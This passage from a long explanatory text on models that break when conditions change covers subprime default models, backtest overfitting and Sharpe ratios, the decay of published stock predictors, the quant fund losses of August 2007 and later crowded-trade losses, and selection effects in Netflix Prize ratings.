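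Both sides agree that lenders examined applicants just below 620 more closely, and that this made those loans safer than the ones just above. They disagree only about why lenders did it, which matters less for a default model. The threshold is therefore good evidence that screening missing from a model's inputs can change the default risk associated with a given credit score.

### What an analyst could have checked in 2003

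An analyst at the end of 2003 would have had a full 24 months of repayment records only for loans from 2001 and earlier. A model fitted to loans from 1997 to 2000 would have predicted that 12% of the 2001 loans would default, when 16% did. The recession was an obvious explanation, and the error was about the same for loans with full and low documentation. The overall default rate then fell from 16.0% for 2001 loans to 11.9% for 2003 loans, which would soon have looked reassuring. Only someone who compared defaults with predictions would have seen that the model's error was increasing.

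Other figures were available without waiting for anyone to default.

| Year of loan | Variation in interest rates explained by score and loan-to-value ratio | Loans with low documentation | Average credit score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1997 | 3% | 25% | 611 |
| 1999 | 8% | 19% | 610 |
| 2001 | 20% | 26% | 611 |
| 2003 | 32% | 39% | 637 |

The rising average score would have made the newer loans look safer to a model. The interest rates gave a better warning, because they showed that lenders no longer set prices as they had for the loans used to build the model. This change was a good reason to find out what lenders were doing, though it didn't prove that screening had worsened, since credit scores might have become more accurate and so deserved more weight.

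An analyst could have checked whether lenders were still screening borrowers by asking what share of applicants they refused at each combination of credit score and loan-to-value ratio in 1998 and in 2003. Among the job changers in the earlier example, refusals would have fallen from 80% to zero while the recorded features stayed the same. The analyst could also have paid experienced loan officers to interview a random sample of recent borrowers and inspect their homes. If the officers would have refused many of these borrowers, the model was relying on screening that no longer took place.

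In *Understanding the Subprime Mortgage Crisis*, Demyanyk and Van Hemert (2011) believe the decline in subprime loan quality was detectable long before the crisis. After adjusting for borrower and loan characteristics and economic conditions, they found that quality had worsened for six years in a row. Rapid growth in house prices hid this between 2003 and 2005. They had hindsight, but an analyst at the time could have looked separately at places where prices had barely risen, because borrowers in difficulty there were less able to avoid default by selling at a profit.

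## Trading rules that fitted past prices by chance

The subprime models relied on links that were real while lenders screened their borrowers. A trading rule can match past prices without any such link, because someone tried many rules and kept the one that matched best. That person believes the rule's record reflects something about the market, but it may reflect only how many rules they tried.

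### What a backtest measures

A trading rule sets out when to buy and sell, for example "hold shares while the index is above its average for the past 200 days." In a *backtest*, a program goes through past prices day by day, simulates the trades the rule would have made, and adds up the gains and losses.

Analysts often summarise the result as a *Sharpe ratio*:

Sharpe ratio = (average return − risk-free return) / standard deviation of returns

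The risk-free return is what an investor could have earned on an investment such as short-term government debt. The standard deviation measures how much the returns vary. If a rule earned an average of 10% a year when government debt paid 2%, and its yearly returns had a standard deviation of 16%, its Sharpe ratio was (10 − 2) / 16 = 0.5. The long-run ratio for the US stock market is roughly 0.4.

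A careless backtest can make a bad trading rule look good. In *Stupid Data Miner Tricks*, Leinweber (1995) warns against leaving out companies that later failed, using revised figures that were not available on the day of the trade, and ignoring the cost of trading. The first two are forms of leakage. Even a backtest without these faults can mislead if someone chose the rule because it did well in that backtest.

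### Butter in Bangladesh

David Leinweber, who worked in quantitative investment, wanted an example of a chance match that was too silly for anyone to take seriously. He searched a United Nations database covering 140 countries for figures that matched the S&P 500, an index of large US companies. Butter production in Bangladesh "explained" 75% of the variation in the index. Adding US butter and cheese production raised this to 95%, and adding both countries' sheep populations raised it to 99%.

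Leinweber's text gives the period as 1983 to 1993, but his charts begin in 1981, and the financial journalist Jason Zweig (2009) describes a 13-year fit, which agrees with the charts. Both periods contain very few yearly values to match. Five columns of random numbers would explain half the variation in 11 yearly values on average, even if nobody searched for columns that fitted well. The charts also plot the level of the index, which rose in most of those years, so almost anything else that grew steadily would have fitted well.

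Leinweber then matched the index perfectly using only the date. A curve with enough bends can pass through any set of points, and he fitted one to the ten yearly closing values from 1983 to 1992. The curve predicted that the index would end 1993 at minus 64,311, but the index ended the year above 400. He added the new value, fitted another perfect curve, and got a prediction of 82,931 for 1994.

Leinweber's more serious point was that a model using interest rates, trade and economic growth could have equally good statistics and be just as worthless as one using butter production, but would sound much more plausible.

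### The best of a hundred worthless rules

The effect of searching can be calculated. Suppose a rule has no skill, so its true Sharpe ratio is zero. Its average return over T years will still differ from zero by luck, typically by the yearly standard deviation divided by √T. Dividing by the yearly standard deviation gives the standard error of the estimated Sharpe ratio:

standard error ≈ 1 / √T

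For five years, this is about 0.45. Using daily prices instead of yearly ones barely helps, because daily prices improve the estimate of how much returns vary but not the estimate of the average return.

A worthless rule has only a 1.3% chance of showing a Sharpe ratio of 1 or more over five years. If someone tries 100 independent worthless rules, the chance that all of them stay below 1 is 0.9873^100, or about 28%, so there is a 72% chance that at least one reaches 1. The largest of 100 independent draws from a bell curve is on average about 2.5 standard errors above the mean. The standard error here is 0.45, so the best of the 100 rules will show a Sharpe ratio of about 1.1 on average.

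| Worthless rules tried | Expected best Sharpe ratio over 5 years | Over 20 years |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 0.69 | 0.34 |
| 100 | 1.12 | 0.56 |
| 1,000 | 1.45 | 0.72 |
| 10,000 | 1.72 | 0.86 |

If a set of trading rules fitted past prices only by chance, even the best-performing rule has an expected Sharpe ratio of zero on later prices. The same reasoning applies outside finance, for example to the 50 million search queries that Google's engineers compared with flu records.

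A researcher can easily try 100 rules, because ten choices for the length of the average and ten for how long to hold the shares make 100 combinations. These would be variations on one idea with similar results, so they would count as fewer than 100 independent rules. But the count should also include every rule the researcher tried and abandoned.

An investor usually sees only the trading rule that performed best. *Pseudo-Mathematics and Financial Charlatanism* (2014) proves that high simulated performance is easy to achieve after fairly few attempts, and points out that analysts and academics rarely report how many they made. By the calculation above, about 50 attempts are enough to raise the expected best ratio over five years to 1.

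### Testing on the other half

A held-out test could not expose the red admission forms, but it should work better for trading rules, because a rule that did well by luck has no advantage on prices that weren't used to choose it.

It is hard to keep held-out prices from influencing the choice of rule. Leinweber warned that each time researchers check the held-out data, they do a little more data mining. A worthless rule has about a 13% chance of a Sharpe ratio above 0.5 in five held-out years. If a researcher tests five independent worthless rules on the same years, there is about a 51% chance that at least one will pass. Researchers' memory of past markets can also influence the choice. The Economist's *False Hope* (2015) gives the example of someone who designs a rule that avoids bank shares in 2007 and 2008, then "tests" it on those years. Campbell Harvey, a finance researcher quoted in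 the article, says the only true test is to wait and see whether the rule works in the future.

A test on data held back from fitting can still mislead if researchers try several dates for splitting the data before choosing one. Hansen and Timmermann (2011), in *Choice of Sample Split in Out-of-Sample Forecast Evaluation*, show that this can more than triple the rate at which standard tests wrongly find that a forecast works.

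One remedy is to divide the history in many ways instead of one. The following steps use these divisions to estimate the *probability of backtest overfitting*.

1. Collect the past returns of every rule tried, including the abandoned ones, and cut the history into an even number of equal blocks.
2. Take half of the blocks and find the rule that performed best on them.
3. Rank that rule against all the others on the remaining blocks.
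4. Repeat this for every possible way of choosing half of the blocks. With 16 blocks, there are 12,870 ways.
5. Count how often the chosen rule ranked below the median on the blocks that were not used to choose it. That share is the estimate.

The example below uses invented returns for three rules over four one-year blocks, with total return instead of the Sharpe ratio to keep the arithmetic simple.

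| Rule | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Year 4 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 11% | −2% | 1% | −3% | 7% |
| B | −2% | 5% | −4% | 3% | 2% |
| C | 2% | 2% | 1% | 1% | 6% |

There are six ways to choose two of the four years. Rule A wins in all three that include year 1, and each time it comes last in the other two years. When the choice is based on years 2 and 4, B wins and then comes last. In the remaining two cases, C wins and then comes second, which is the median. The chosen rule ranks below the median in four of six cases, so the estimated probability is 67%. A would have come first in an ordinary backtest, though its whole profit came from one good year.

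If no rule has any skill, the estimate will be about 50% on average, because the rule that does best on one half of the data is no more likely than the others to do well on the other half. If one rule is much better than the rest, the estimate will be close to zero. The estimate will be too low if the researcher leaves out failed attempts. It also can't detect a relationship that held throughout the recorded history and later stopped holding. Before August 2007, for instance, several quantitative funds had earned real profits from a source they had partly misunderstood.

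Leinweber suggested rerunning the whole search on random data as a simpler check. If the best model built from random data looks about as good as the one built from real data, the original model is probably no better than luck.

### From backtest to live trading

Quantopian was a website where members of the public could write and backtest trading rules. *All that Glitters Is Not Gold* (Wiecki, Campbell and colleagues, 2016) compared the backtests of 888 of these rules with their performance on at least six months of later prices. The backtested Sharpe ratio explained less than 2.5% of the variation in the later results.

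Six months is a very short test, so this result is weaker evidence against the backtests than it seems. The standard error of a Sharpe ratio over half a year is about 1.4, so luck would dominate the later results even if the backtests were perfect. Suppose the rules' true Sharpe ratios had a standard deviation of 0.5 and the backtests measured them exactly. The backtests would still explain only about 11% of the variation over six months. The study's better evidence of overfitting is that the more often an author had backtested a rule, the further its later performance fell short of the backtest. The noise from a short test wouldn't by itself produce that pattern.

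Investment banks had similar trouble with strategies they developed and sold. Alpha Architect (2018) summarises a study of 215 of these strategies, in which the median strategy's Sharpe ratio was 73% lower in live use than in the backtest.

### Published predictors

Academic researchers have found hundreds of company characteristics that appear to predict which shares will do better than others. One is the ratio of a company's book value (the assets minus the debts in its accounts) to its stock market value. To test such a predictor, researchers typically simulate buying the shares that rank highest on it and betting against those that rank lowest. The profit is the predictor's return.

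McLean and Pontiff (2016), in *Does Academic Research Destroy Stock Return Predictability?*, tracked 97 published predictors of stock returns over three periods: the years covered by the original study, the years between the end of that sample and publication, and the years after publication. Compared with the first period, average returns were 26% lower in the second and 58% lower in the third.

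Few investors could have read about the predictor before publication, so copying cannot explain most of the early decline. McLean and Pontiff treat 26% as an upper limit on the effect of data mining, since other things may have lowered returns too. They attribute the other 32 percentage points to investors who read the research and traded on it, which moved prices and reduced the profit. The pattern of returns supports this, because they remained higher among shares that were risky or hard to trade, where copying costs more.

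Unlike a rule that fitted past prices by chance, a copied rule was linked to returns at first, but the link weakened because people traded on it. The link between authorized-user accounts and repayment weakened in a similar way when people paid to be listed on strangers' credit accounts.

The timing of the decline makes the second explanation less certain. *Does Peer-Reviewed Research Help Predict Stock Returns?* (Chen, Lopez-Lira and Zimmermann, 2022, since revised) examined a larger set of predictors. Average returns fell from 0.72% to 0.37% a month after the end of each predictor's original sample, and from 0.71% to 0.31% after the end of 2004, by which time fast internet connections had become common. The returns are too noisy to show which dividing point fits better, so cheaper and faster trading could explain some of the decline that McLean and Pontiff attributed to publication.

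Harvey and a co-author concluded, in research reported by The Economist, that most empirical findings in finance are "likely false", but later work does not support this for stock predictors. In *Open Source Cross-Sectional Asset Pricing*, Chen and Zimmermann (2021) rebuilt 319 company characteristics from earlier research and judged each by its *t-statistic*, the average return divided by its standard error. A worthless predictor has about a 5% chance of a t-statistic above 1.96 or below -1.96. Of the 161 characteristics that had been clearly significant in the original papers, 98% again had a t-statistic above 1.96.

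That result rules out most errors of calculation, but not luck. If someone recomputed the best of 100 worthless rules on the same prices, it would look just as good. Returns from after the original sample periods are stronger evidence. If the predictors had all been lucky, those returns would have averaged about zero, but about half of the original return remained. Some individual predictors may still be worthless. Cakici (2025) tested 19,440 variations of one published method for forecasting the whole market and found that its success depended on choices that had seemed minor.

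### Whether an economic reason helps

The usual advice is to trust a rule only if there is an economic reason for it. The economist John Cochrane wrote in a textbook that the best hope of finding lasting patterns is to "try to understand the fundamental macroeconomic sources of risk". Suppose some shares earn more because they do especially badly in recessions. Investors who learn this have no reason to rush to buy, so the extra return should last. If the shares earn more because investors have misjudged them, the extra return should disappear once investors notice.

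Chen and colleagues tested this by comparing published predictors with ones found by a purely mechanical search. They built about 29,000 ratios from 242 items, nearly all from company accounts, by dividing one item by another or the change in one item by the earlier level of another. For each of 173 published predictors, they selected every ratio with a t-statistic beyond 2 in the years the original paper studied, then tracked the predictor and the selected ratios in later years. In the March 2025 version of the paper, the published predictors kept 52% of their original return and the selected ratios kept 50%.

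The researchers also read the original papers to see how each explained its predictor. The papers attributed 34 predictors to risk and 105 to investors' mistakes, and took no clear position on the other 34. The risk-based predictors lost about 66% of their return, compared with 43% for the rest, although the difference was only marginally significant. The March 2025 version therefore concluded that risk-based predictors did worse than others. The latest version, from December 2025, claims only that they did about as well as mined ratios. Only predictors without a theoretical explanation showed signs of doing modestly better. Varma's *The Emperor Has No Alpha*, a trader's summary of that version, puts their advantage at 9 to 31 percentage points, depending on the measure. This advantage may have little to do with theory, because many of these predictors used past share prices, which the mined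 ratios left out.

Mathematical rigour did not help either, though only 24 of the predictors had a formal model behind them. One model explained why companies that own a lot of property should earn higher returns, and it matched many features of the US economy. The predictor's original sample ended in 2005, and from then to 2023 it earned an average of 0.08% a month. But returns like these vary by about 3.5% from month to month, so the standard error of an 18-year average is about 0.24%. A predictor with a true return of 0.4% a month could have done as badly by chance.

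The economist Tyler Cowen wrote on his blog, Marginal Revolution (2026), that finance theory was "in even more trouble than we had thought". The study supports the narrower conclusion that the explanations published between 1973 and 2016 were poor guides to which predictors would last. Some researchers may have found the pattern first and looked for an explanation afterwards. Such an explanation adds little evidence, because a clever researcher can usually think of one even for a pattern that arose by chance.

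In one case in the study, mining failed completely. Following a suggestion by Harvey, Chen and colleagues grouped companies by the first, second or third letter of their stock market symbols, and formed 3,160 portfolios that each bought one group and bet against another. They kept the portfolios with a t-statistic above 2, but in later years these returned about zero on average.

The search through company accounts was nine times as large, yet its results lasted much better. This seems to conflict with the calculation for 100 worthless rules, but that calculation assumed that every rule was worthless. Suppose instead that each rule's past return is the sum of a stable part and a lucky part, and that both vary across rules in a bell curve around zero. The share of a chosen rule's return that should survive is then

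variance of the stable part / (variance of the stable part + variance of the lucky part)

The number of rules tried does not appear in this formula. If the two variances are equal, half of the return survives, which is close to what happened with the accounting ratios. The return on rules based on letters has no stable part, so none of it survives. About 6,000 of the accounting ratios passed the t-statistic test in a typical sample, whereas about 1,300 would have passed by luck if the ratios had been as worthless as the letters.

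Background knowledge therefore protected the mined rules in one respect. A company's debts and inventories affect its value, unlike the letters of its ticker symbol, so a search through the accounts could find real relationships.

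## Quantitative stock funds in August 2007

Even a trading rule that earns real profits, rather than one that matched past prices by luck, can fail suddenly if many funds follow similar rules and sell at the same time. This seems to have happened in the second week of August 2007 to quantitative hedge funds, private investment funds that choose trades with statistical models. Newspapers reported that some of the most consistently profitable of these funds had lost 5% to 30% so far that month. Most of the losses came in three days, and the US stock market as a whole rose on the first two.

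Hedge funds keep their positions secret, so the best-known account comes from outsiders. Khandani and Lo (2007), in *What Happened to the Quants in August 2007?*, simulated how a simple trading rule of the general type these funds used would have performed.

### Buying yesterday's losers

Many of the funds that lost money were *long/short* and *market-neutral*. A fund is long in a share it owns, and it shorts a share by borrowing and selling it, hoping to buy it back later at a lower price. If a market-neutral fund has $100 in long positions and $100 in short ones, a 2% rise in every share earns it $2 on the long positions and loses it $2 on the short ones. Its profit therefore depends on whether the shares it bought do better than the shares it shorted.

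The simulated rule buys the shares that did worse than average yesterday and shorts those that did better:

ωᵢ = −(1/N) × (Rᵢ − Rₘ)

Here ωᵢ is today's position in share i, Rᵢ is that share's return yesterday, and Rₘ is the average return of all N shares. A negative ωᵢ means a short position. The further a share's return was from the average, the larger the position. The positions add up to zero, so the long and short sides are equal.

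Here is an example with three invented shares, whose average return yesterday was 1%. The positions are scaled up to $100 on each side.

| Share | Return yesterday | ωᵢ | Position today | Return today | Profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | +4% | −0.0100 | Short $100 | −0.5% | $0.50 |
| B | 0% | +0.0033 | Long $33.33 | +0.3% | $0.10 |
| C | −1% | +0.0067 | Long $66.67 | +0.6% | $0.40 |

The total profit is $1. US rules required an ordinary investor to put up at least $100 of capital for these positions, so the return is 1%. The trading rule makes money here because yesterday's movements partly reversed. If A had risen by 0.5% and B and C had fallen by 0.3% and 0.6%, it would have lost $1.

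### Possible sources of the profit

One reason for such reversals is mispricing. If traders overreact to bad news, a share falls too far and then recovers.

Another is that the rule supplies *liquidity*, meaning that it trades with people who want to trade immediately. Suppose a pension fund has to sell a large block of shares today. It may find enough buyers only by accepting a lower price, and the buyers earn the difference when the price recovers. Official dealers on the stock exchanges had traditionally supplied liquidity, and hedge funds had begun to compete with them.

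Funds with similar models could also profit while money flows into them, because their purchases push up the prices of the shares they all own. The gain lasts only until the money flows out again.

Khandani and Lo measured the rule's total return but did not divide it among these sources. They inferred the roles of overreaction and liquidity from how the rule works and from earlier theory. That theory also allows for some shares reacting to news a day later than others. A slow share looks like a loser on the day the others rise, so the rule buys it just before it catches up, even though nobody has overreacted.

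The simulation did not estimate price support, which is an unlikely explanation for the returns of a rule that changes its positions every day. The simulated returns also fell as the funds grew, which is what competition would produce. Price support is more plausible for funds that held the same cheap shares for months, but the simulation can't show how much of their profit came from it.

### Falling returns and rising leverage

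In 1995 the simulated rule earned an average of 1.38% a day, or about 345% a year. Nobody could have earned this in practice, because the rule required trading nearly 4,800 stocks every day and the simulation ignored the cost. The highest returns came from the smallest companies, whose shares cost about $11 on average. On most exchanges, prices then moved in steps of 12.5 cents, which was more than 1% of that price. A dealer might have earned a gap of that size between buying and selling prices, but most other traders would have paid it.

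The return then fell in most years. Khandani and Lo attributed this to competition, better trading technology, smaller price steps and a calmer stock market.

Funds could make up for smaller returns with *leverage*, using borrowed money to hold larger positions. The usual measure is the total of the long and short positions divided by the fund's own capital. In the three-share example, the positions total $200 and the capital is $100, so the leverage is 2:1. At 8:1, the same positions need $25 of capital, so any gain or loss is four times as large as a percentage of capital.

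| Year | Average daily return at 2:1 | Leverage needed to match the 1998 return |
|---|---|---|
| 1998 | 0.57% | 2.0 to 1 |
| 2000 | 0.44% | 2.6 to 1 |
| 2002 | 0.45% | 2.5 to 1 |
| 2004 | 0.37% | 3.0 to 1 |
| 2006 | 0.15% | 7.8 to 1 |
| 2007, to August | 0.13% | 9.0 to 1 |

The last column is calculated, not taken from records of what funds borrowed. Khandani and Lo later wrote that leverage ratios from 4:1 to 10:1 were quite common among such funds.

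### Three days of losses

The rule's simulated returns for August 7 to 10 were as follows.

| Day | Return at 2:1 | Return at 8:1 |
|---|---|---|
| Tuesday, August 7 | −1.16% | −4.64% |
| Wednesday, August 8 | −2.83% | −11.33% |
| Thursday, August 9 | −2.86% | −11.43% |
| Friday, August 10 | +5.92% | +23.67% |

The rule's three-day loss was 7.6 standard deviations, based on how much its returns had varied in 2006. A loss that large should practically never happen if returns follow a bell curve. David Viniar, the chief financial officer of Goldman Sachs, said his bank had seen "25-standard deviation moves, several days in a row". Such figures are better evidence of wrong risk estimates than of extraordinarily bad luck.

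At 2:1 leverage, the loss for the week was only 0.43%, because Friday's gain recovered most of the earlier losses. But a fund at 8:1 would have turned $100 on Tuesday morning into about $75 by Thursday evening. If it kept the same leverage, it would have had about $93 by the end of Friday. If it halved its positions before Friday, it would have had $84, and if it closed them all, it would have stayed at $75.

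Khandani and Lo found no sign of stress in the simulated rule's returns for August 1998, when Russia defaulted on its government bonds and the large hedge fund Long-Term Capital Management nearly collapsed, although that crisis also forced funds to sell investments to repay lenders. They suggested that in 1998 fewer firms traded both bonds and shares, less money followed rules of this kind, and the funds using them borrowed less. A test of the rule on prices from 1995 to 2006 would therefore have shown it coming through a severe financial crisis unharmed.

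### The unwind hypothesis

Khandani and Lo proposed that one or more large funds had sold off, or "unwound", their share portfolios in a hurry. The sequence they suggested was roughly this:

1. A firm that traded in several markets lost money elsewhere, probably on investments linked to subprime mortgages, and needed to raise cash or reduce its borrowing.
2. It closed its share positions because they were the easiest to trade. This meant selling the shares it owned and buying back the ones it had shorted.
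3. The first group of shares fell and the second rose, so other funds with similar positions lost money.
4. Those funds cut their own positions, either voluntarily or because they had reached limits set by their lenders. This moved prices further in the same direction.
5. When the selling stopped, or new buyers noticed the distorted prices, much of the movement reversed.

The funds had similar positions because they had studied the same historical data and found the same patterns, such as the tendency of cheap shares to do better than expensive ones. Many also used the same commercial software to control risk.

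Friday's rebound is the best evidence for this account in the daily prices. If investors had learned something new about the companies, prices would probably have stayed at their new levels. The wider market had no major losses on Tuesday and Wednesday, which also points to a cause within this group of funds. But the prices can't show who sold first, or why. Khandani and Lo acknowledged that several managers might have decided independently to reduce their borrowing, without realising how many others held the same shares.

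### Evidence from individual trades

In *What Happened To The Quants In August 2007?*, Khandani and Lo (2008) tested the explanation on about 805 million trades in the shares of 1,500 US companies, made between July and September 2007. They also ranked the companies on five measures popular with quantitative funds. Three compared a company's share price with its assets, earnings or cash flow, and the other two measured recent growth in its share price or earnings.

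If funds were closing positions based on these measures, trading should have been unusually heavy in the companies ranked near the top or bottom, which a fund would have bought or shorted. The rankings always explained less than 5% of the differences in trading between companies before July, but more than 10% in early August. This is good evidence that people were trading on these measures, though it does not show who was trading or whether they were forced to.

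The first study had dated the start of the losses to August 7, but the new trade data suggested that funds had been closing positions since July. There was a short burst of selling on August 1, from about 10:45 to 11:30 a.m., and a longer one on August 6, from the market's opening until about 1 p.m.

Khandani and Lo simulated a faster rule to study the supply of liquidity. Every five minutes, it bought the worst-performing 10% of stocks from the previous five minutes and shorted the best-performing 10%. In the two weeks before August 6, it gained an average of 0.04% to 0.07% per five-minute trade. It lost a little on August 6 and 7, then lost an average of 0.19% per trade on August 8. That day it lost money in every industry and company-size group they examined.

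"What Happened to the Quants in August 2007?" suggests that some hedge funds that normally bought falling shares may have stopped doing so after the losses on August 6 and 7. Official dealers on the New York Stock Exchange had to keep trading, but hedge funds could stop at any time. Without these funds, each sale would have moved prices further.

Khandani and Lo also estimated that a $5,000 trade on July 26 moved a share's price as much as a $353,000 trade had on July 2. This large gap in trade size reflects only a 50% increase in the effect on price, because in their formula that effect depends on the logarithm of the trade's size.

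Traders who could wait did well. Under a daily version of the rule with 2:1 leverage, positions chosen from price movements on August 8 lost 3.99% the next day but were up 8.20% after five days. The movements were still reversing, as the rule assumed, but too slowly for many funds to wait.

### Whether the models were wrong

These results support the view that the models' forecasts were sound in August 2007 and only the financing failed. Khandani and Lo largely agreed. They described the losses as a short-term effect of sudden selling, not a lasting breakdown in the relationships that made the strategies profitable. The simulated rule was gaining again by the end of the month.

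They illustrated the point with a portfolio based on the identification numbers of US shares. Suppose several large funds own shares with odd numbers and short those with even numbers. If one fund has to close its positions quickly, the others will lose money, even though the numbers have nothing to do with the companies. Funds with good reasons for choosing the same shares would suffer the same losses, so no one can tell from the losses whether the funds had good reasons for their choices.

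The objection is weaker when applied to the estimates of risk. To decide how much to borrow, a fund needed to estimate how much it might lose, and it usually based that estimate on how much its returns had varied in the past. Those records came from years in which few similar funds had sold at once. In Haavelmo's terms, simultaneous selling had a large potential influence on the funds' losses but almost no factual influence in the data. The crisis of 1998 did not provide the missing evidence, because too little money was following such rules at the time.

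The funds may have helped to create the low volatility they measured. By buying falling shares and selling rising ones, they reduced price movements. Khandani and Lo suggested that the growth of these strategies had contributed to the decline in stock market volatility, and that low volatility estimates were then used to justify more borrowing. If so, the risk estimates were accurate only while the funds kept trading, and they failed when funds began to withdraw and accurate estimates mattered most.

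The funds' small losses before August 2007 count as a right result for the wrong reasons, at least for managers who believed the losses were small because they held hundreds of shares and balanced long positions against short ones. Those precautions helped, but the results also depended on similar funds not selling at the same time. The case is much weaker for the funds' returns, because there is little evidence that their forecasts were based on something false.

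Nobody knows how many managers held that belief. Khandani and Lo wrote that the losses were probably so large partly because people were generally unaware of how crowded these strategies had become. In 2007 they also wrote that some people in the industry already knew what had happened, but a year later they thought even those directly involved might not have understood all of it.

Some managers and investors may still have understood the danger and accepted it. Khandani and Lo described a gamble with a 98% chance of winning $100,000 and a 2% chance of losing $1 million. It pays $78,000 on average, so a well-informed person who could survive the loss might reasonably take it. For managers and investors who saw their strategy this way, the losses of August 2007 were an expected cost and there was no mismatch.

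### Later losses

Quantitative funds lost money again in the summer of 2025, but this time slowly. MSCI's *Unraveling Summer 2025's Quant Fund Wobble* (2025) cites a Goldman Sachs estimate that these funds lost 4.2% between June and late July, while US shares rose by around 8%. Managers who pick shares by studying individual companies did not have similar losses.

The trouble came partly from short positions. Heavily shorted shares rose, while shares in profitable companies lagged. A fund has to buy back shares to close a short position, so when many funds do this together, they raise the price for one another. According to a Goldman Sachs note described in Reuters' *Quantitative hedge funds on track for worst month in five years* (2025), the funds were trying to leave crowded trades of this kind.

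MSCI, which sells models for measuring investment risk, also found that the losses were larger than an ordinary risk model would predict. Such a model estimates a separate effect for each characteristic of a share, such as being heavily shorted or unusually volatile, and adds the effects up. During these weeks, shares with both characteristics rose by more than the sum of the two effects. A fund that had shorted them would have lost more than its model predicted, even if the model had estimated each effect correctly.

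MSCI thought it plausible that funds closing crowded positions had caused this but, as in 2007, the analysts did not know what the funds owned. The recovery was slower and less complete than in 2007. Hedgeweek's *Quant hedge funds pare back July losses after challenging summer* (2025) reports that funds regained around 30% of their July losses in the last week of the month, and that quantitative stock funds finished July down roughly 2%.

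Quantitative funds had further losses in 2026. In July, Mackenzie and Cooper's *AI selloff drives quant funds' worst performance since August* reported that the year's gains at funds trading by algorithm had shrunk from 14.4% to 10.8% in just over two weeks. Goldman Sachs attributed the losses to bets against some of the most crowded parts of the market.

October was worse. Systematic funds lost 3.6% and funds run by stock pickers lost 3.5%, according to Goldman Sachs figures in Hedgeweek's *Hedge funds slash leverage at fastest pace since March amid October losses*. It was the first month in which both groups lost more than 3% since the bank's records began in 2016. Institutional Investor's *Even Market-Neutral Funds Couldn’t Escape the AI Slump in October* reports that an index of market-neutral stock funds fell by 2.48%, while the S&P 500 fell by only 0.87%.

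Crowding probably contributed to the October 2026 losses, but its effect is harder to separate from other causes than it was in 2007. Investors were reacting to the US midterm elections, rising oil prices and doubts about AI companies, and Hedgeweek's *Crowded trades trigger widespread hedge fund losses as October selloff extends* (2026) mentions turmoil in credit markets. In August 2007 quantitative funds took almost all the losses, whereas in October 2026 stock pickers lost about as much as quantitative funds.

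Single-day losses suggest that different kinds of fund had come to hold similar positions. *Hedge Fund Stock Pickers Lost 2.9% in a Week* (2026) reports that from the start of the pandemic to the end of 2025, there was no day on which stock-picking, systematic and multi-strategy funds all fell by more than 0.8%. This happened three times in 2026, on February 4, July 28 and October 15. Shared positions would explain these days even if no fund had to sell, because bad news about the same companies would have hurt all three groups at once.

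## Early recommenders and the ratings people chose to give

Quantitative funds may have reduced the price movements they used to estimate their risk. Recommenders, the programs that suggest films, songs or products, can influence their own data more directly. In the 2000s they learned largely from ratings, and people mostly rated things they had chosen or a recommender had shown them. A program could predict those ratings well but still predict poorly how people would rate the rest of the catalogue.

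### Predicting a missing rating

*Collaborative filtering* uses other people's ratings to predict what a person will think of an item, and needs no information about the item itself. Here is an invented table of ratings, from one star to five.

| | Film A | Film B | Film C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 5 | 5 | 1 |
| Ben | 1 | ? | 5 |
| Cleo | 4 | 4 | ? |

Cleo's tastes resemble Ana's, and Ben's are the opposite, so Ben will probably dislike Film B and Cleo will probably dislike Film C. *Matrix factorization* turns this reasoning into arithmetic. It gives each person and each film a number, called a factor, and multiplies the two:

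predicted rating = 3 + (person's factor × film's factor)

Suppose the fitting procedure gives Ana a factor of 2, Ben −2 and Cleo 1, and gives Films A and B a factor of 1 and Film C −1. These numbers reproduce all seven known ratings and predict one star from Ben for Film B and two stars from Cleo for Film C. Someone who had seen the films might notice that A and B are horror films and C is a romance, but the program has only the ratings. Real systems use many factors for each person and film. *Matrix Factorization Techniques for Recommender Systems* (Koren, Bell and Volinsky, 2009) notes that some factors correspond to recognisable qualities, such as depth of character development, while others have no clear meaning.

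The usual measure of accuracy was the *root-mean-square error*, or RMSE:

RMSE = √(sum of (predicted rating − actual rating)² / number of ratings)

If Ben then gives Film B two stars and Cleo gives Film C four, the errors are 1 and 2, and the RMSE is √((1 + 4) / 2), or about 1.58. Squaring makes one large error count for more than several small ones with the same total. The calculation includes only ratings that people gave, so if Ben never watches Film B, nobody will find out whether the prediction of one star was right.

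### The Netflix Prize

In October 2006 Netflix, which then mainly rented out DVDs by post, offered $1 million for a system with a root-mean-square error (RMSE) 10% lower than that of its own program, Cinematch. Netflix published about 100 million dated ratings of 17,770 films by 480,189 anonymous customers. Entrants had to predict another 2.8 million ratings. Netflix told them their RMSE on half of these, the quiz set, but used the other half, the test set, to choose the winner. This stopped entrants from tuning their systems to the test set.

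According to *Statistical Significance of the Netflix Challenge* (2012), predicting each film's average rating gave an RMSE of 1.0540 on the quiz set. Cinematch scored 0.9514 on the quiz set and 0.9525 on the test set. The target was 10% lower than Cinematch's test score, or 0.8572. In September 2009 Netflix gave the prize to BellKor's Pragmatic Chaos, a merger of three teams. It scored 0.8567 on the test set. Another team matched that score but submitted 20 minutes later.

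The winning entry combined hundreds of models. *The BellKor Solution to the Netflix Grand Prize* (Koren, 2009) describes the simplest kind, which ignores individual taste. Suppose the average rating is 3.7 stars, *Titanic* usually gets 0.5 more than average, and a customer called Joe usually gives 0.3 less. The model predicts that Joe will give *Titanic* 3.9 stars. When the team let these adjustments vary over time, the model scored 0.9555 on the quiz set, almost as good as Cinematch.

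The team then added the number of films the customer had rated on the same day. The RMSE fell to 0.9278, well below Cinematch's. But the model still had no information about which kinds of film each customer liked, so it could not make personal recommendations.

Koren attributed the link between a film's ratings and the number of films a person rated that day to selection. Someone who rates many films in one day is mostly remembering films they saw long ago. People who loved a popular film remember it, while people who disliked it tend to forget it and leave it out. The reverse happens with notoriously bad films, because people who hated them remember them as bad examples. The number of ratings in a day therefore indicates who is likely to be rating a given film. Koren argued that if this explanation was right, a recommender should treat the effect as noise and remove it.

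He presented this as a hypothesis, but it fits two of his findings. The daily count was useful for adjusting a film's average but much less useful for adjusting a customer's. It also added little to models that already included individual taste. In one such model, it lowered the RMSE only from 0.8885 to 0.8870, so it can't explain much of the winning score.

### The films on the test list

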